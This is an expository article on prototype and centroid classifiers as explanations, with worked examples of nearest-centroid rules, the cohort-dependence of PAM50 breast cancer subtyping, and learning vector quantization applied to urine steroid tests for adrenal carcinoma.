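# Prototype and centroid classifiers as explanations: when representative examples make decisions legible and when they mislead

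## How a classifier decides by distance, and what its prototypes can explain

A prototype classifier compares each new case with a small number of stored representatives, called prototypes, and gives it the label of the closest one. The prototypes may be averages of measurements, points that a training procedure has placed, or real examples from the data. Researchers have built such classifiers for gene profiles, hormone tests, photographs of birds and medical scans. These classifiers have a reputation for being easy to understand, because a person who wonders why a bird was labelled a sparrow can look at the stored sparrow it matched. How much the person learns by looking depends on how the classifier calculates which prototype is closest.

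### Cases as points, and what can stand for a class

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant". The description is usually a row of numbers called features, such as the activity of a gene or the brightness of a pixel. A case with two features can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A case with 500 features is a point in a 500-dimensional space, which can't be drawn, but distance works the same way there. The usual measure, Euclidean distance, squares the difference between two cases in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the sum. It treats all features alike, so the choice of units matters. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its squared differences 100 times larger.

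The most direct way to classify by distance is to store every labelled example and give a new case the label of its nearest neighbour. In *Prototype-based Models for the Supervised Learning of Classification Schemes*, Biehl, Hammer and Villmann (2017) point out that a single mislabelled example can then distort the border between classes near it, and that a large collection takes a long time to search. A few well-placed prototypes give smoother borders and leave a person far less to inspect.

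The simplest prototype is the centroid, the average of each feature over all training examples in the class. The nearest-centroid rule gives a new case the label of the class whose centroid is closest. A centroid need not match any real example. For instance, the average of 1, 2 and 9 is 4. Their medoid, the real example with the smallest total distance to the others, is 2. If a class forms two separate clumps, its centroid can fall in the gap between them, where there are no examples.

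When the examples in a class form separate clumps, a classifier can use several prototypes for that class. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its examples. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final centres can depend on the starting ones. K-medoids is similar but requires every centre to be a real example. Analysts can run either procedure on each class separately and use the resulting centres as prototypes.

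The difference between averages and real examples is easy to see when the data are images. In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) used 7,291 scanned digits from handwritten US postal codes to compare ten k-means centres per digit with about a hundred individual images chosen by their own method. The individual images were sharper and more varied, since each k-means centre blends many people's handwriting into one blurred figure. For other kinds of data, an average has no readable form. Their example is a dataset of English words, where a centroid would be a mixture of hundreds of words. They also note that prototypes free to lie anywhere can make fewer classification errors than prototypes that must be real examples.

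A training procedure can also place prototypes by trial and error. In the original version of Teuvo Kohonen's learning vector quantization, the program draws a training example at random, finds the nearest prototype, and moves it a small step towards the example if their labels agree or away if they differ. Biehl and colleagues expect prototypes trained this way to settle in positions typical of their class. But the steps away are meant to keep the classes apart, and they do nothing to keep a prototype where examples of its own class are dense.

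A representative prototype lies where the data of its class are dense, so it shows what is typical of that class. A discriminative prototype lies where it helps separate the classes, and it may be quite untypical of its own. Bien and Tibshirani observe that methods for shrinking a training set tend to keep examples on the border between classes, because those examples determine where the border runs. Their own method keeps examples from regions where one class dominates. An odd-looking 7 that could almost be a 1 may be very useful to a classifier but a poor example of how people write sevens. Choosing prototypes for typicality can also make classification worse. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, k-medoids, which picks the prototypes of each class without regard to the others, produced an erratic border.

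### The nearest-centroid rule is a linear classifier

Write x for the new case and μ for a centroid, both as rows of numbers. The product μ·x means: multiply the two rows feature by feature and add up the results. The squared length ‖μ‖² is μ·μ. The squared distance between case and centroid then expands, just as (a − b)² does in school algebra:

‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 μ·x + ‖μ‖²

The first term, ‖x‖², contains no centroid. It is the same for every class and cannot affect which class comes out closest, so one may drop it. Halving what remains and reversing its sign turns "smallest distance" into "largest score":

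choose the class with the largest μ·x − ½‖μ‖²

Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with the centroid's coordinates as the weights, so the classifier is linear. The border between two classes is a straight line (a flat surface in more dimensions) that crosses the segment joining their centroids at its midpoint and at a right angle.

The derivation does not require μ to be an average. *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026), a paper on learning from networks, proves the same identity as a lemma for any choice of one prototype per class. With several prototypes per class, the border consists of connected straight pieces, each halfway between two prototypes from different classes.

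### Nearest does not mean near

The term that dropped out, ‖x‖², is the one that grows when a case lies far from everything. To see the consequence, suppose a workshop sorts tiles into two kinds by width and height in centimetres. Tiles of kind A average 1 wide and 1 high, and tiles of kind B average 5 wide and 1 high, so their centroids are (1, 1) and (5, 1). A new tile measures 2 by 1. Its squared distance is 1 to A and 9 to B, so the rule assigns it to A, and anyone who saw the average tiles would agree.

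Another tile measures 2 by 11. Its squared distances are 101 to A and 109 to B. The rule also assigns this tile to A, by the same margin of 8, although a strip eleven centimetres high resembles neither kind. A's linear score is width + height − 1 and B's is 5 × width + height − 13. Height adds the same amount to both scores, so the rule chooses A whenever the width is below 3, whatever the height.

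Converting distances into probabilities does not help. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses a common formula that takes the exponential of minus the squared distance for each class and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The result depends only on the difference between the squared distances, so both tiles are classified as A with a probability of 99.97 per cent. A designer could add a rule that rejects any case too far from all prototypes, but the plain nearest-centroid rule has no such threshold.

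Now suppose that the workshop had trained its classifier on taller tiles, with centroids at (1, 7) and (5, 7). The distances change and the decisions do not:

| New tile | Centroids | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | (1, 1) and (5, 1) | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 × 11 | (1, 1) and (5, 1) | 101 | 109 | 8 |
| 2 × 1 | (1, 7) and (5, 7) | 37 | 45 | 8 |
| 2 × 11 | (1, 7) and (5, 7) | 17 | 25 | 8 |

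The border is still at a width of 3. With the low centroids, the 2 × 1 tile looks like a good match and the 2 × 11 tile looks like a poor one; with the tall centroids, the 2 × 11 tile is the closer match. Yet the two classifiers agree on the label of every possible tile. Moving the centroids closer together, to (2, 1) and (4, 1), also leaves the border in place, though the margins shrink.

The more features there are, the more ways the prototypes can move without changing any decision. With five classes and 500 features, the differences between the centroids span at most four dimensions. That leaves at least 496 independent directions in which all five centroids could shift together without changing any label. So the classifier's decisions do not determine its prototypes, and a feature on which a prototype looks striking may have had no influence on any decision. In *Prototype Classification*,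 Graf, Bousquet and colleagues use the same freedom to bring linear classifiers that people do not usually think of in terms of prototypes, such as the support vector machine, into one framework with the class-average rule. A pair of prototypes is therefore one of many ways to describe a straight border.

### Distances inside a neural network

Raw features work poorly for photographs. Shifting a picture of a bird by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value, even though the bird stays the same. Modern systems therefore measure distance in a latent space, the space of numerical features that a neural network computes from its input. The part of the network that computes these features is called the backbone.

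Snell and colleagues built an early and simple version for few-shot classification, the task of recognising new classes from a handful of examples each. Their network turns every image into a list of numbers, averages the lists of each class into a centroid, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centroid. Training consists of many small mock tasks. In each one, the program draws some classes at random, computes centroids from a few of their examples, classifies other examples from the same classes, and adjusts the network to raise the probability of the right labels. Snell and colleagues note that the last step is still a linear classifier, but suggest that this does no harm because the network can learn all the necessary nonlinear transformations beforehand.

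One of their comparisons indicates how much accuracy depends on the space in which distances are measured. On a benchmark of small photographs, with five classes and a single example of each, their system was right 49 per cent of the time. A plain nearest-neighbour rule using features from an ordinary image network was right 29 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 20 per cent. The average of a single example is the example itself, so both methods stored the same pictures as representatives. The gain must have come from the features and the way of measuring distance between them.

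A person looking for an explanation sees two photographs and may notice that both birds have a red crown. But the program compared two lists of 1,600 numbers, and the distance between them may be small for some other reason. An average of five such lists has no corresponding photograph. In the tile example, one can check which measurements counted by reading the scores, but the coordinates in latent space have no names, so the same check requires experiments.

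### The data, the model, or one decision

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by both the part of machine learning one wants to explain and the part one uses to explain it. In a prototype classifier, one always explains with the stored point, but one may want to explain the data, the model or a single decision. A prototype can explain one of these well and fail to explain another.

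As an explanation of the data, the centroid of kind A gives the average size of the A tiles in the training set, one centimetre by one. This is true and may be useful whatever a classifier does with it, but it leaves out how much the tiles varied. An explanation of the model has to show how it treats cases in general, which for the tiles is "A if narrower than three centimetres". A reader could work this out from the two centroids and the distance rule, but pictures of two average tiles do not make it obvious, and someone who saw only the picture of A would probably think that being low counted in favour of A. An explanation of one decision has to show why this tile got this label.

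Explanations of the model and of single decisions are both judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they describe what the model actually used. "The 2 × 11 tile is an A because it looks like a typical A" is unfaithful, because the tile does not look like a typical A and the rule did not require it to. A faithful explanation is "It is closer to the average A than to the average B." Since this is a comparison, showing only the winning prototype leaves out half of what decided the classification.

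A stricter requirement is that an explanation be sufficient, meaning that every input matching it receives the same prediction. "Narrower than three centimetres" meets this requirement, but a distance to the prototype meets it only when that distance is small. The centroids A, at (1, 1), and B, at (5, 1), are 4 apart, so any tile less than 2 from A is nearer to A than to B. The 2 × 1 tile is 1 from A, so that distance is a sufficient explanation. The 2 × 11 tile is about 10 from A, but so are many tiles that the rule classifies as B, so its distance is not sufficient.

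A model is interpretable by design if its explanation is part of the computation that makes the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is computed afterwards, for a model that was not built to give one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models after the fact "is likely to perpetuate bad practices" and that designers should build models to be interpretable from the start. Prototype classifiers are an obvious candidate because they compute their predictions from distances to the prototypes. But a post-hoc method can produce a display that looks the same for any opaque network, by retrieving the training images most similar to the new one, so viewers cannot tell from the display whether those images had any part in the decision.

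The argument for design seems right up to a point, but the tiles show its limit. The nearest-centroid rule is fully open to inspection, yet a person can look at its prototypes and still form a false belief about what it does. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* quotes two definitions of interpretability: the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The second has the advantage that researchers can test it by showing people the prototypes and some new cases and counting how often they predict the model's label.

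### Why prototypes might suit human readers

The expectation that they will do well on such a test comes partly from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people reliably grade members of a category by how typical they are, rating a chair, for example, as a better example of furniture than a radio. To find out where these grades come from, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things in six categories, such as fruit and vehicles. Other people had already rated how typical each thing was on a seven-point scale. The more attributes a thing shared with the rest of its category, the more typical people had rated it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. When other participants judged how similar the things were to one another, the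 typical ones came out near the centre of the resulting map, roughly where a centroid would lie. Rival exemplar theories hold that people store individual examples and compare new cases with those, rather than with a summary of the category. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer reported in 1978 that a model of this kind fitted their experiments better than prototype models did. The prototype and exemplar accounts correspond roughly to the nearest-centroid and nearest-neighbour rules, and in both, people classify things by their similarity to something they remember.

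The parallel is loose. *Prototype-based models in machine learning* (2016) draws it, but notes that the role of prototypes and exemplars in the mind is still being researched. A narrower claim has better support. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people categorise typical items faster and learn a category more easily from typical examples. This supports using representative prototypes to teach someone what is in a dataset. It does not necessarily support using them to check a machine's decision, because the machine's measure of similarity may differ from the person's. Rosch and Mervis also found that typical members of a category tend to belong less to other categories, and argued that natural categories form so that these two properties occur together. Everyday concepts therefore seldom force a choice between representative and discriminative prototypes, though two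 tumour types that differ in a few hormones may well do so.

### What to ask of a particular system

All this leaves four things to find out about any prototype classifier before trusting its examples as explanations.

- What distance does it use, and on what? Biehl and colleagues call the choice of distance a key step in the design. Some systems learn from the data how heavily each feature should count, and some image networks compare parts of pictures, since, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) remarks, matching one whole case against another whole case can be too crude.
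- Is the prototype a real example? If it is an average or a learned point, somebody has to decide how to show it, and what appears on the screen may differ from what the program compares.
- Does the prototype account for the decision? A faithful answer has to include the rival prototypes as well as the features that made the difference.
- Did anyone test it on people? A claim that prototypes help doctors or other users needs a measurement of what those users did with them, including the cases in which the classifier was wrong.

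## Breast cancer subtypes assigned by average gene profiles

Pathologists have long told cancers apart by looking at stained tissue under a microscope. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also used microarrays, chips that measure how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. These measurements describe each tumour as a row of numbers, one per gene, and the centroid for each kind of tumour is the average of its rows. Unlike the coordinates of a latent space, each number corresponds to a named gene whose function a biologist can look up, so these centroids should be among the prototypes most likely to make a classifier legible.

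### Centroids with most of the genes removed

*Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression* (Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) uses measurements of 2,308 genes in small round blue cell tumours, a group of four childhood cancers, with 63 tumours for training and 20 for testing. The plain nearest-centroid rule mislabelled 5 of the 20 test tumours, and fully explaining any one decision would have required all 2,308 genes. With so many genes and so few patients, many differences between the class averages are due to chance in sampling. The paper's method therefore shrinks all the differences and drops those that reach zero.

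The method first puts the differences on a common scale. For gene i and class k it computes

dᵢₖ = (x̄ᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ) / (mₖ(sᵢ + s₀))

Here x̄ᵢₖ is the gene's average in the class, x̄ᵢ is its average over all training tumours, and sᵢ is its typical spread within classes. The factor mₖ adjusts for class size. The constant s₀, the median of all the sᵢ, stops barely active genes from producing large values by chance. A gene therefore gets a large d if its class average is far from its overall average and its level varies little among tumours of the same class.

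The second step, soft thresholding, moves every d towards zero by a fixed amount Δ and sets it to zero if it would cross over:

d′ᵢₖ = sign(dᵢₖ) × max(|dᵢₖ| − Δ, 0)

With Δ = 2, for instance, 3.1 becomes 1.1, −2.5 becomes −0.5, and 1.4 becomes 0. The program then rebuilds each centroid from the overall average and the shrunken differences: x̄′ᵢₖ = x̄ᵢ + mₖ(sᵢ + s₀)d′ᵢₖ. If a gene's d′ is zero in every class, all the centroids have the same value for it, so it no longer affects the comparison, just as height didn't for the tiles.

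To choose Δ, the program holds out a tenth of the training tumours, builds centroids from the rest, counts the errors on the held-out tenth, and repeats this for each of the other nine tenths. The chosen value, Δ = 4.34, left 43 genes. The shrunken centroids classified all 63 training tumours and all 20 test tumours correctly. An earlier neural network also made no test errors, but it used 96 genes. With only 20 test tumours, however, a classifier with a true error rate of 14 per cent would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

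This classifier is about as legible as a distance classifier can be. Tibshirani and colleagues plot each centroid as its differences from the overall average, so features shared by all classes do not appear. Nearly all of the 43 genes differ from that average in only one of the four cancers, so a reader can see which genes mark which disease. The reader can also calculate how much each gene contributed to placing a particular tumour nearer to one centroid than to another.

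The list shows which genes the classifier uses, but it is not evidence that those genes cause the cancers, or even that they are the best markers. Rhabdomyosarcoma is a cancer of muscle-like cells, yet some of the genes that identified it are not generally active in muscle. Of eight proteins that pathologists stain for to tell the four cancers apart, only one had its gene on the list, partly because the chip did not measure most of the others. The activity of different genes also tends to rise and fall together, so a gene that was dropped may be nearly as informative as one that was kept.

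Keeping fewer genes can also reduce accuracy. On a second dataset, of two kinds of leukaemia, cross-validation favoured keeping about 1,000 genes, but Tibshirani and colleagues chose a larger Δ that left a more manageable 21. With those 21 genes, the classifier still made only 2 errors on 34 test samples, compared with 4 for an earlier method that used 50 genes. They argue that the method is easy to interpret because such lists are short, but they did not test what readers could do with them.

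They also tested the classifier on five samples that belonged to none of the four childhood cancers. It gave each one a label, but with a lower probability than it gave genuine cases with the same label. A lower probability is not a reliable warning, though, as the near-certain label for the eleven-centimetre tile showed.

### From childhood cancers to PAM50

The breast cancer subtypes came from gene-expression data, whereas the four childhood cancers were established diagnoses before anyone computed a centroid. From 2000 onwards, researchers grouped breast tumours by the similarity of their expression profiles and named the groups luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. This kind of clustering sorts a whole collection of tumours at once and doesn't provide a rule for classifying a new patient's tumour.

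Parker, Mullins and colleagues (2009), in *Supervised Risk Predictor of Breast Cancer Based on Intrinsic Subtypes*, introduced PAM50, a rule for assigning tumours to subtypes. They clustered 189 breast tumours on 1,906 genes and found 122 tumours in statistically distinct groups that matched the known subtypes. From these they selected 50 genes and computed the centroids. They built the normal-like centroid from healthy breast tissue and treated that label as a quality check, because a tumour sample that receives it may contain too much normal tissue. They computed the centroids with the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, whose software was called PAM, but picked the genes with a simpler statistical test because it gave fewer errors in cross-validation.

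PAM50 measures closeness by rank correlation. It ranks the 50 genes by their activity in the new tumour and in each centroid, then assigns the tumour to the subtype whose ranking best matches its own.

The subtypes partly match the results of a routine test for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that lets the hormone oestrogen stimulate a tumour's growth. Most breast cancers have this receptor. In the test data of Parker and colleagues, 73 per cent of receptor-positive tumours were luminal and 5 per cent basal-like, while 11 per cent of receptor-negative tumours were luminal and 50 per cent basal-like. Among 761 patients who had received no drug treatment after surgery, the subtype helped to predict relapse even when the model already included tumour size, spread to the lymph nodes and receptor status. Three of the paper's authors owned stock in a company with an interest in the subject.

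No separate laboratory test settles whether a tumour is really luminal B, so when researchers refer to subtyping errors, they usually mean disagreement with the original clusters or with another version of the classifier.

### How the other patients can change a label

Microarray readings depend on the chip, the laboratory and the handling of the tissue. *The removal of multiplicative, systematic bias* (2008) shows the effect in 1,107 breast tumours from six studies. On a map of the uncorrected profiles, the tumours grouped by study. Subtracting each gene's average over all the tumours in a study, which is called centring, made them group by subtype instead. PAM50 users also centre each gene, usually on its median, before they compare a tumour with the stored centroids.

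Centring assumes that any difference between two cohorts, or groups of patients analysed together, comes from the equipment. If the patients themselves differ, centring can change a tumour's class. For example, a classifier might use a single gene, with a centroid at +1.5 for the first class and one at −1.5 for the second. If a tumour has a measured level of 6 and its cohort has a mean of 5, its centred value is +1. This is closer to the first centroid, so the classifier assigns the tumour to the first class. In a cohort with a mean of 8, the same tumour has a centred value of −2 and is assigned to the second class.

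Rank correlation still depends on the cohort used for centring, because centring subtracts a different amount from each gene and can change their order. Suppose there are three genes, the centroids are (1.5, 0, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0, 1.5), and a tumour's expression values are (6, 5, 6). If the cohort medians are (5, 5, 7), centring gives (1, 0, −1), which has the same order as the first centroid. If the medians are (8, 5, 5), it gives (−2, 0, 1), which has the same order as the second. Changing the cohort shifts the tumour's values but not the centroids, and the shift may be in the direction that separates the classes.

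Researchers had found this in real data by 2007. They assigned 99 breast tumours to subtypes using an earlier set of five centroids, and centring seemed to help. When they classified only the 65 receptor-positive tumours, many were assigned to subtypes where such tumours would not be expected. They then predicted receptor status, which a laboratory assay had already established, while varying the share of receptor-positive tumours in the test set. Accuracy depended heavily on that share with centring but not without it.

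### How many labels change

The most complete figures for PAM50 come from Zhao, Rødland and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups*. They started with 118 tumours from PAM50's own training cohort, 54 receptor-positive and 64 receptor-negative. They removed 43 of the receptor-positive tumours, then recentred and reclassified the remaining 75. Twenty-five changed labels, although their measurements and the centroids stayed the same.

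The effect was even larger when all the tumours in a cohort were of one kind. Median-centring puts about half the tumours above zero and half below on every gene, even on a gene that is high in all of them. When Zhao and colleagues classified the 57 clearest basal-like tumours as a separate cohort, only 12 were labelled basal-like, while 17 were labelled luminal A, 16 luminal B, 8 HER2-enriched and 4 normal-like.

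To correct this, they propose subtracting a value based on the full training cohort instead of the new cohort's own median. In the training cohort, the median for the oestrogen receptor gene, *ESR1*, was 1.68, which lay at the 20th percentile among receptor-positive tumours. In a Norwegian cohort of only receptor-positive tumours, the median was 3.34 and the 20th percentile was 1.3. A Norwegian tumour with a level of 3 therefore scores −0.34 under standard centring, which subtracts the median, but 1.7 under the proposed method, which subtracts the 20th percentile. The positive score is the sensible result for a tumour that has the receptor.

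The table shows how many tumours each method gave the expected label. In the last two cohorts, most tumours should fit that label, but not necessarily all. Triple-negative tumours have no oestrogen or progesterone receptors and no excess of HER2, a protein that promotes growth.

| Tumours classified together | Expected label | Standard centring | Adjusted centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 basal-like, training cohort | Basal-like | 12 | 56 |
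| 35 HER2-enriched, training cohort | HER2-enriched | 7 | 27 |
| 23 luminal A, training cohort | Luminal A | 6 | 21 |
| 12 luminal B, training cohort | Luminal B | 2 | 12 |
| 48 receptor-positive, Norway | Luminal A or B | 21 | 39 |
| 77 triple-negative, US cancer atlas | Basal-like | 28 | 63 |

The first four rows make the adjusted method look better than it is, because the same tumours supplied the centroids and the percentiles. The last row is better evidence because it uses PAM50 labels that the US atlas had already published for these 77 tumours. The atlas computed those labels within its full and much more varied collection. The adjusted method agreed with 72 of them, and standard centring agreed with 36.

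Zhao and colleagues got their highest PAM50 error rates when they skipped centring, presumably because the stored centroids are in centred units and a raw profile is not. But the 2007 researchers could skip centring in their receptor experiment if they did so for both the training and test tumours.

A doctor checking a PAM50 label could have the five centroids, the names of the 50 genes and her patient's centred values, recompute every correlation without finding a mistake, and still not know that the label would have been different if the tumour had been analysed with other patients. The explanation "This tumour is most like the average basal-like tumour" omits that the comparison is relative to the patients in the analysis. To make the explanation complete, the laboratory would also have to show the raw measurements and the 50 values it subtracted to centre them, and say which patients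 those values came from.

### Doing without the other patients

The dependence on a cohort is awkward because stored centroids were meant to classify one tumour at a time. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2006), in *The molecular portraits of breast tumors are conserved across microarray platforms*, called their set of five breast cancer centroids a "Single Sample Predictor". Several such predictors were soon in use, with different gene lists and different training tumours. Weigelt, Mackay and colleagues (2010), in *Breast cancer molecular profiling with single sample predictors*, re-examined them on existing data. Weigelt and Reis-Filho (2010), in *Molecular profiling currently offers no more than tumour morphology and basic immunohistochemistry*, summarised the finding that the predictors reliably identified only basal-like cancers and that assignment to any other subtype depended on the method.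 Centring is only one possible reason, since the predictors also differed in their centroids.

In 2015, Eric Paquet and Michael Hallett introduced absolute intrinsic molecular subtyping (AIMS), which replaces average profiles with comparisons between pairs of genes. It checks whether one gene is more active than another in the same tumour, and uses no other patient's data to classify that tumour. Eriksson, Marzouka and colleagues (2021) point out in *A comparison of rule-based and centroid single-sample multiclass predictors for transcriptomic classification* that predictors of this kind do not vary with the make-up of the cohort and could perhaps work without the usual preprocessing. As an explanation, the comparisons are easy to check one at a time, but unlike an average profile, they do not show what a typical tumour looks like.

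A stable method can still disagree with the older labels. *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping* (2024) compared methods on tumours from two drug trials. In the first, AIMS and PAM50 agreed on 69 per cent of 224 tumours, using the same kind of sequencing data. In the second, AIMS agreed with a research version of Prosigna, the commercial form of PAM50, on 54 per cent of 222 tumours. AIMS called two thirds of Prosigna's basal-like tumours HER2-enriched. The second trial had profiled its tumours on two platforms, so some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. The paper treats Prosigna as the gold standard and recommends a standardised test, but agreement rates do not measure which method describes the tumours better.

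### A fixed frame for the clinic

Prosigna keeps the centroid method and standardises the measurements. *Development and verification of the PAM50-based Prosigna breast cancer gene signature assay* (2015) reports that the test's developers trained new centroids for four subtypes on 514 preserved tumour samples, all measured on one type of machine. The test also measures eight genes used only to calibrate the signal, along with positive and negative controls, according to *Biomarkers in Breast Cancer* (2023). A hospital laboratory can therefore test one patient without assembling a cohort, although the result still depends on the reference population behind the centroids, which is the same for every patient.

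The US Food and Drug Administration approved the test in 2013, and several clinical guidelines include it, according to *Genomic Assays in Node Positive Breast Cancer Patients* (2021). Doctors use it mainly for postmenopausal women with early, hormone-sensitive cancer. The test gives the subtype and a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the cancer will return elsewhere in the body within ten years. The score also depends on tumour size and how fast the cells are dividing, so similarity to a centroid explains the subtype but only part of the score.

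Research laboratories mostly work with their own data and software. *BreastSubtypeR* (2025), which presents a software package for subtyping, describes clinical practice as standardised and research use as fragmented, with PAM50 still the standard for most purposes. Some studies build their own reference set. *Contrasting breast cancer molecular subtypes across serial tumor progression stages* (2015) used samples from a trial that excluded HER2-positive patients, so it merged them with 623 outside tumours before centring. Other studies use the correction by Zhao and colleagues, including *Prognostic and molecular multi-platform analysis of CALGB 40603 (Alliance)* (2025), which reanalysed a trial in triple-negative cancer. *Genomic and immune profiling of breast cancer brain metastases* (2025) ran the subtyping several times with different groups of samples to check whether the labels changed.

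In *Breast cancer clustering integrating complete gene expression profiles and genetic ancestry*, published in 2025 or later, researchers ran PAM50 twice on 204 tumours from 12 projects. In one run they corrected the data for differences between projects and classified all the tumours together; in the other they classified each project's uncorrected data separately. Twenty-four tumours, or 12 per cent, changed subtype between the runs. Many of the 204 tumours were borderline, and in the combined run the most probable subtype had a probability below 0.6 for 73 of them.

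## Adrenal tumours classified with learned steroid profiles

Kohonen's learning vector quantization (LVQ) adjusts its prototypes during training when they misclassify examples, whereas the PAM50 centroids are averages that are not adjusted for errors. Later versions of LVQ also learn how much weight to give each feature when measuring distance. Endocrinologists and computer scientists have used one of these versions to build a test for cancer of the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and make steroid hormones such as cortisol.

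About 2 per cent of people have an adrenal tumour, which doctors often find by accident on a scan done for another reason. Most are harmless adenomas. A few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which surgeons can cure only by removing the whole tumour. Scans separate the two poorly. Treating every tumour of 4 cm or more as suspicious catches 81 per cent of carcinomas but clears only 61 per cent of benign tumours. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011) looked instead at what the tumours secrete, measuring 32 steroids in urine collected over 24 hours from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They took the logarithm of each value and rescaled it against 88 healthy people, so that 0 is the healthy average and 2 is two standard deviations above it.

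### Moving the prototypes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program uses only two of the steroids, THS and 5-PT. The benign prototype B is at (0, 0) and the malignant prototype M is at (2, 4). The next training case is a carcinoma at (2, 0), which matches M on THS and B on 5-PT. Its squared distance is 4 from B and 16 from M, so the program wrongly labels it benign.

Kohonen's rule moves only the nearest prototype w, by a fraction η of its difference from the case x:

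w ← w + η(x − w) if the labels agree

w ← w − η(x − w) if they differ

With η = 0.1, B moves away from the carcinoma to (−0.2, 0), which raises its squared distance from 4 to 4.84. M does not move. According to *Prototype-based models in machine learning*, a version without labels uses only the first line, and its prototypes should end up where the data are dense.

Kohonen's rule is a recipe for moving points, and it does not minimise any well-defined measure of error. Generalised LVQ (GLVQ), which Sato and Yamada proposed in the 1990s, starts from such a measure. For each training case, it computes

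(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the right label and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the program classifies the case correctly. For the carcinoma it is (16 − 4)/(16 + 4) = 0.6. Training adds up these costs and moves both prototypes in the directions that reduce the total fastest:

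w⁺ ← w⁺ + η · 4d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ − η · 4d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁻)

With η = 1, M moves 4 per cent of the way towards the carcinoma, to (2, 3.84), and B moves away from it by 16 per cent of the distance between them, to (−0.32, 0). The loss for this case falls from 0.6 to 0.47. The carcinoma is still misclassified, but training repeats such steps many times over all the cases.

### Learning which steroids count

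The matrix version, generalised matrix LVQ, also changes the distance itself. It uses a relevance matrix Λ, a square table with one row and one column per steroid:

d(x, w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ (xᵢ − wᵢ)(xⱼ − wⱼ)

Each entry on the diagonal weights one steroid, and these entries add up to 1. If THS has a weight of 0.9, 5-PT has 0.1 and all other entries are zero, the carcinoma at (2, 0) has a distance of 3.6 from the original B and 1.6 from the original M. The program now labels it correctly without moving either prototype.

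The off-diagonal entries of Λ weight pairs of steroids. With 0.5 for each steroid and −0.5 for the pair, the distance becomes half the square of (difference in THS − difference in 5-PT). A case that exceeds the prototype by the same amount on both steroids counts as a perfect match. Since the values are logarithms, this roughly compares the ratio of the two steroids. Training adjusts Λ and the prototypes together to lower the same cost. To prevent negative distances, the program learns a second matrix Ω and sets Λ = ΩᵀΩ. This is equivalent to transforming the data with Ω and then measuring ordinary Euclidean distance.

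With one prototype per class and one shared matrix, the classifier is linear, like the nearest-centroid rule. If Λ is diagonal, a steroid's influence on the decision is proportional to its relevance multiplied by the gap between the prototypes on that steroid. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for THS and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for 5-PT. THS has nine times the relevance of 5-PT but only 4.5 times the influence, so a reader needs both the prototypes and the matrix to work out each steroid's influence.

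### What the relevance weights taught clinicians

Arlt and colleagues trained the matrix version 1,000 times, each time on a random 90 per cent of the patients, and tested it on the rest. On average it correctly classified 90 per cent of the carcinomas and 90 per cent of the adenomas. With only the nine most relevant steroids, both figures were 88 per cent.

The three steroids with the highest relevance were THS, 5-PT and 5-PD. All three come from precursors, substances that the adrenal gland normally turns into finished hormones. THS, for instance, is a breakdown product of 11-deoxycortisol, which an enzyme converts into cortisol in a healthy gland. Arlt and colleagues conclude that carcinoma cells carry out the early steps of hormone production but often fail to complete it. Even the 12 carcinoma patients whose routine tests had shown no hormone excess had raised precursor levels in their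 urine.

Doctors could have learned most of this without a classifier. Smaller studies had already found raised precursors in carcinoma patients, and ordinary statistical comparisons of the two groups gave similar results. The relevance matrix also ranked the steroids, so the researchers could shorten the list for a faster machine that could measure about ten at a time. Two standard linear methods failed on the full set of 32 steroids because one fitted chance patterns and the other never reached a solution, but both came close to the LVQ results on the shortened lists. A single steroid may be enough in some groups of patients. *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* describes a 2015 study in which a cut-off on THS alone identified all 27 carcinomas, with a specificity of 99 per cent.

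The patients in the 2011 study were easier to classify than those who most need the test. Of the 45 carcinoma patients, 36 already had metastases, and *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* argues that such cases pose no real diagnostic problem. Arlt and colleagues found no effect of metastasis on the steroid pattern, but only nine of the carcinoma patients had no metastases. Three of the 2011 paper's authors were involved in a patent application for the method.

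### The test on new patients

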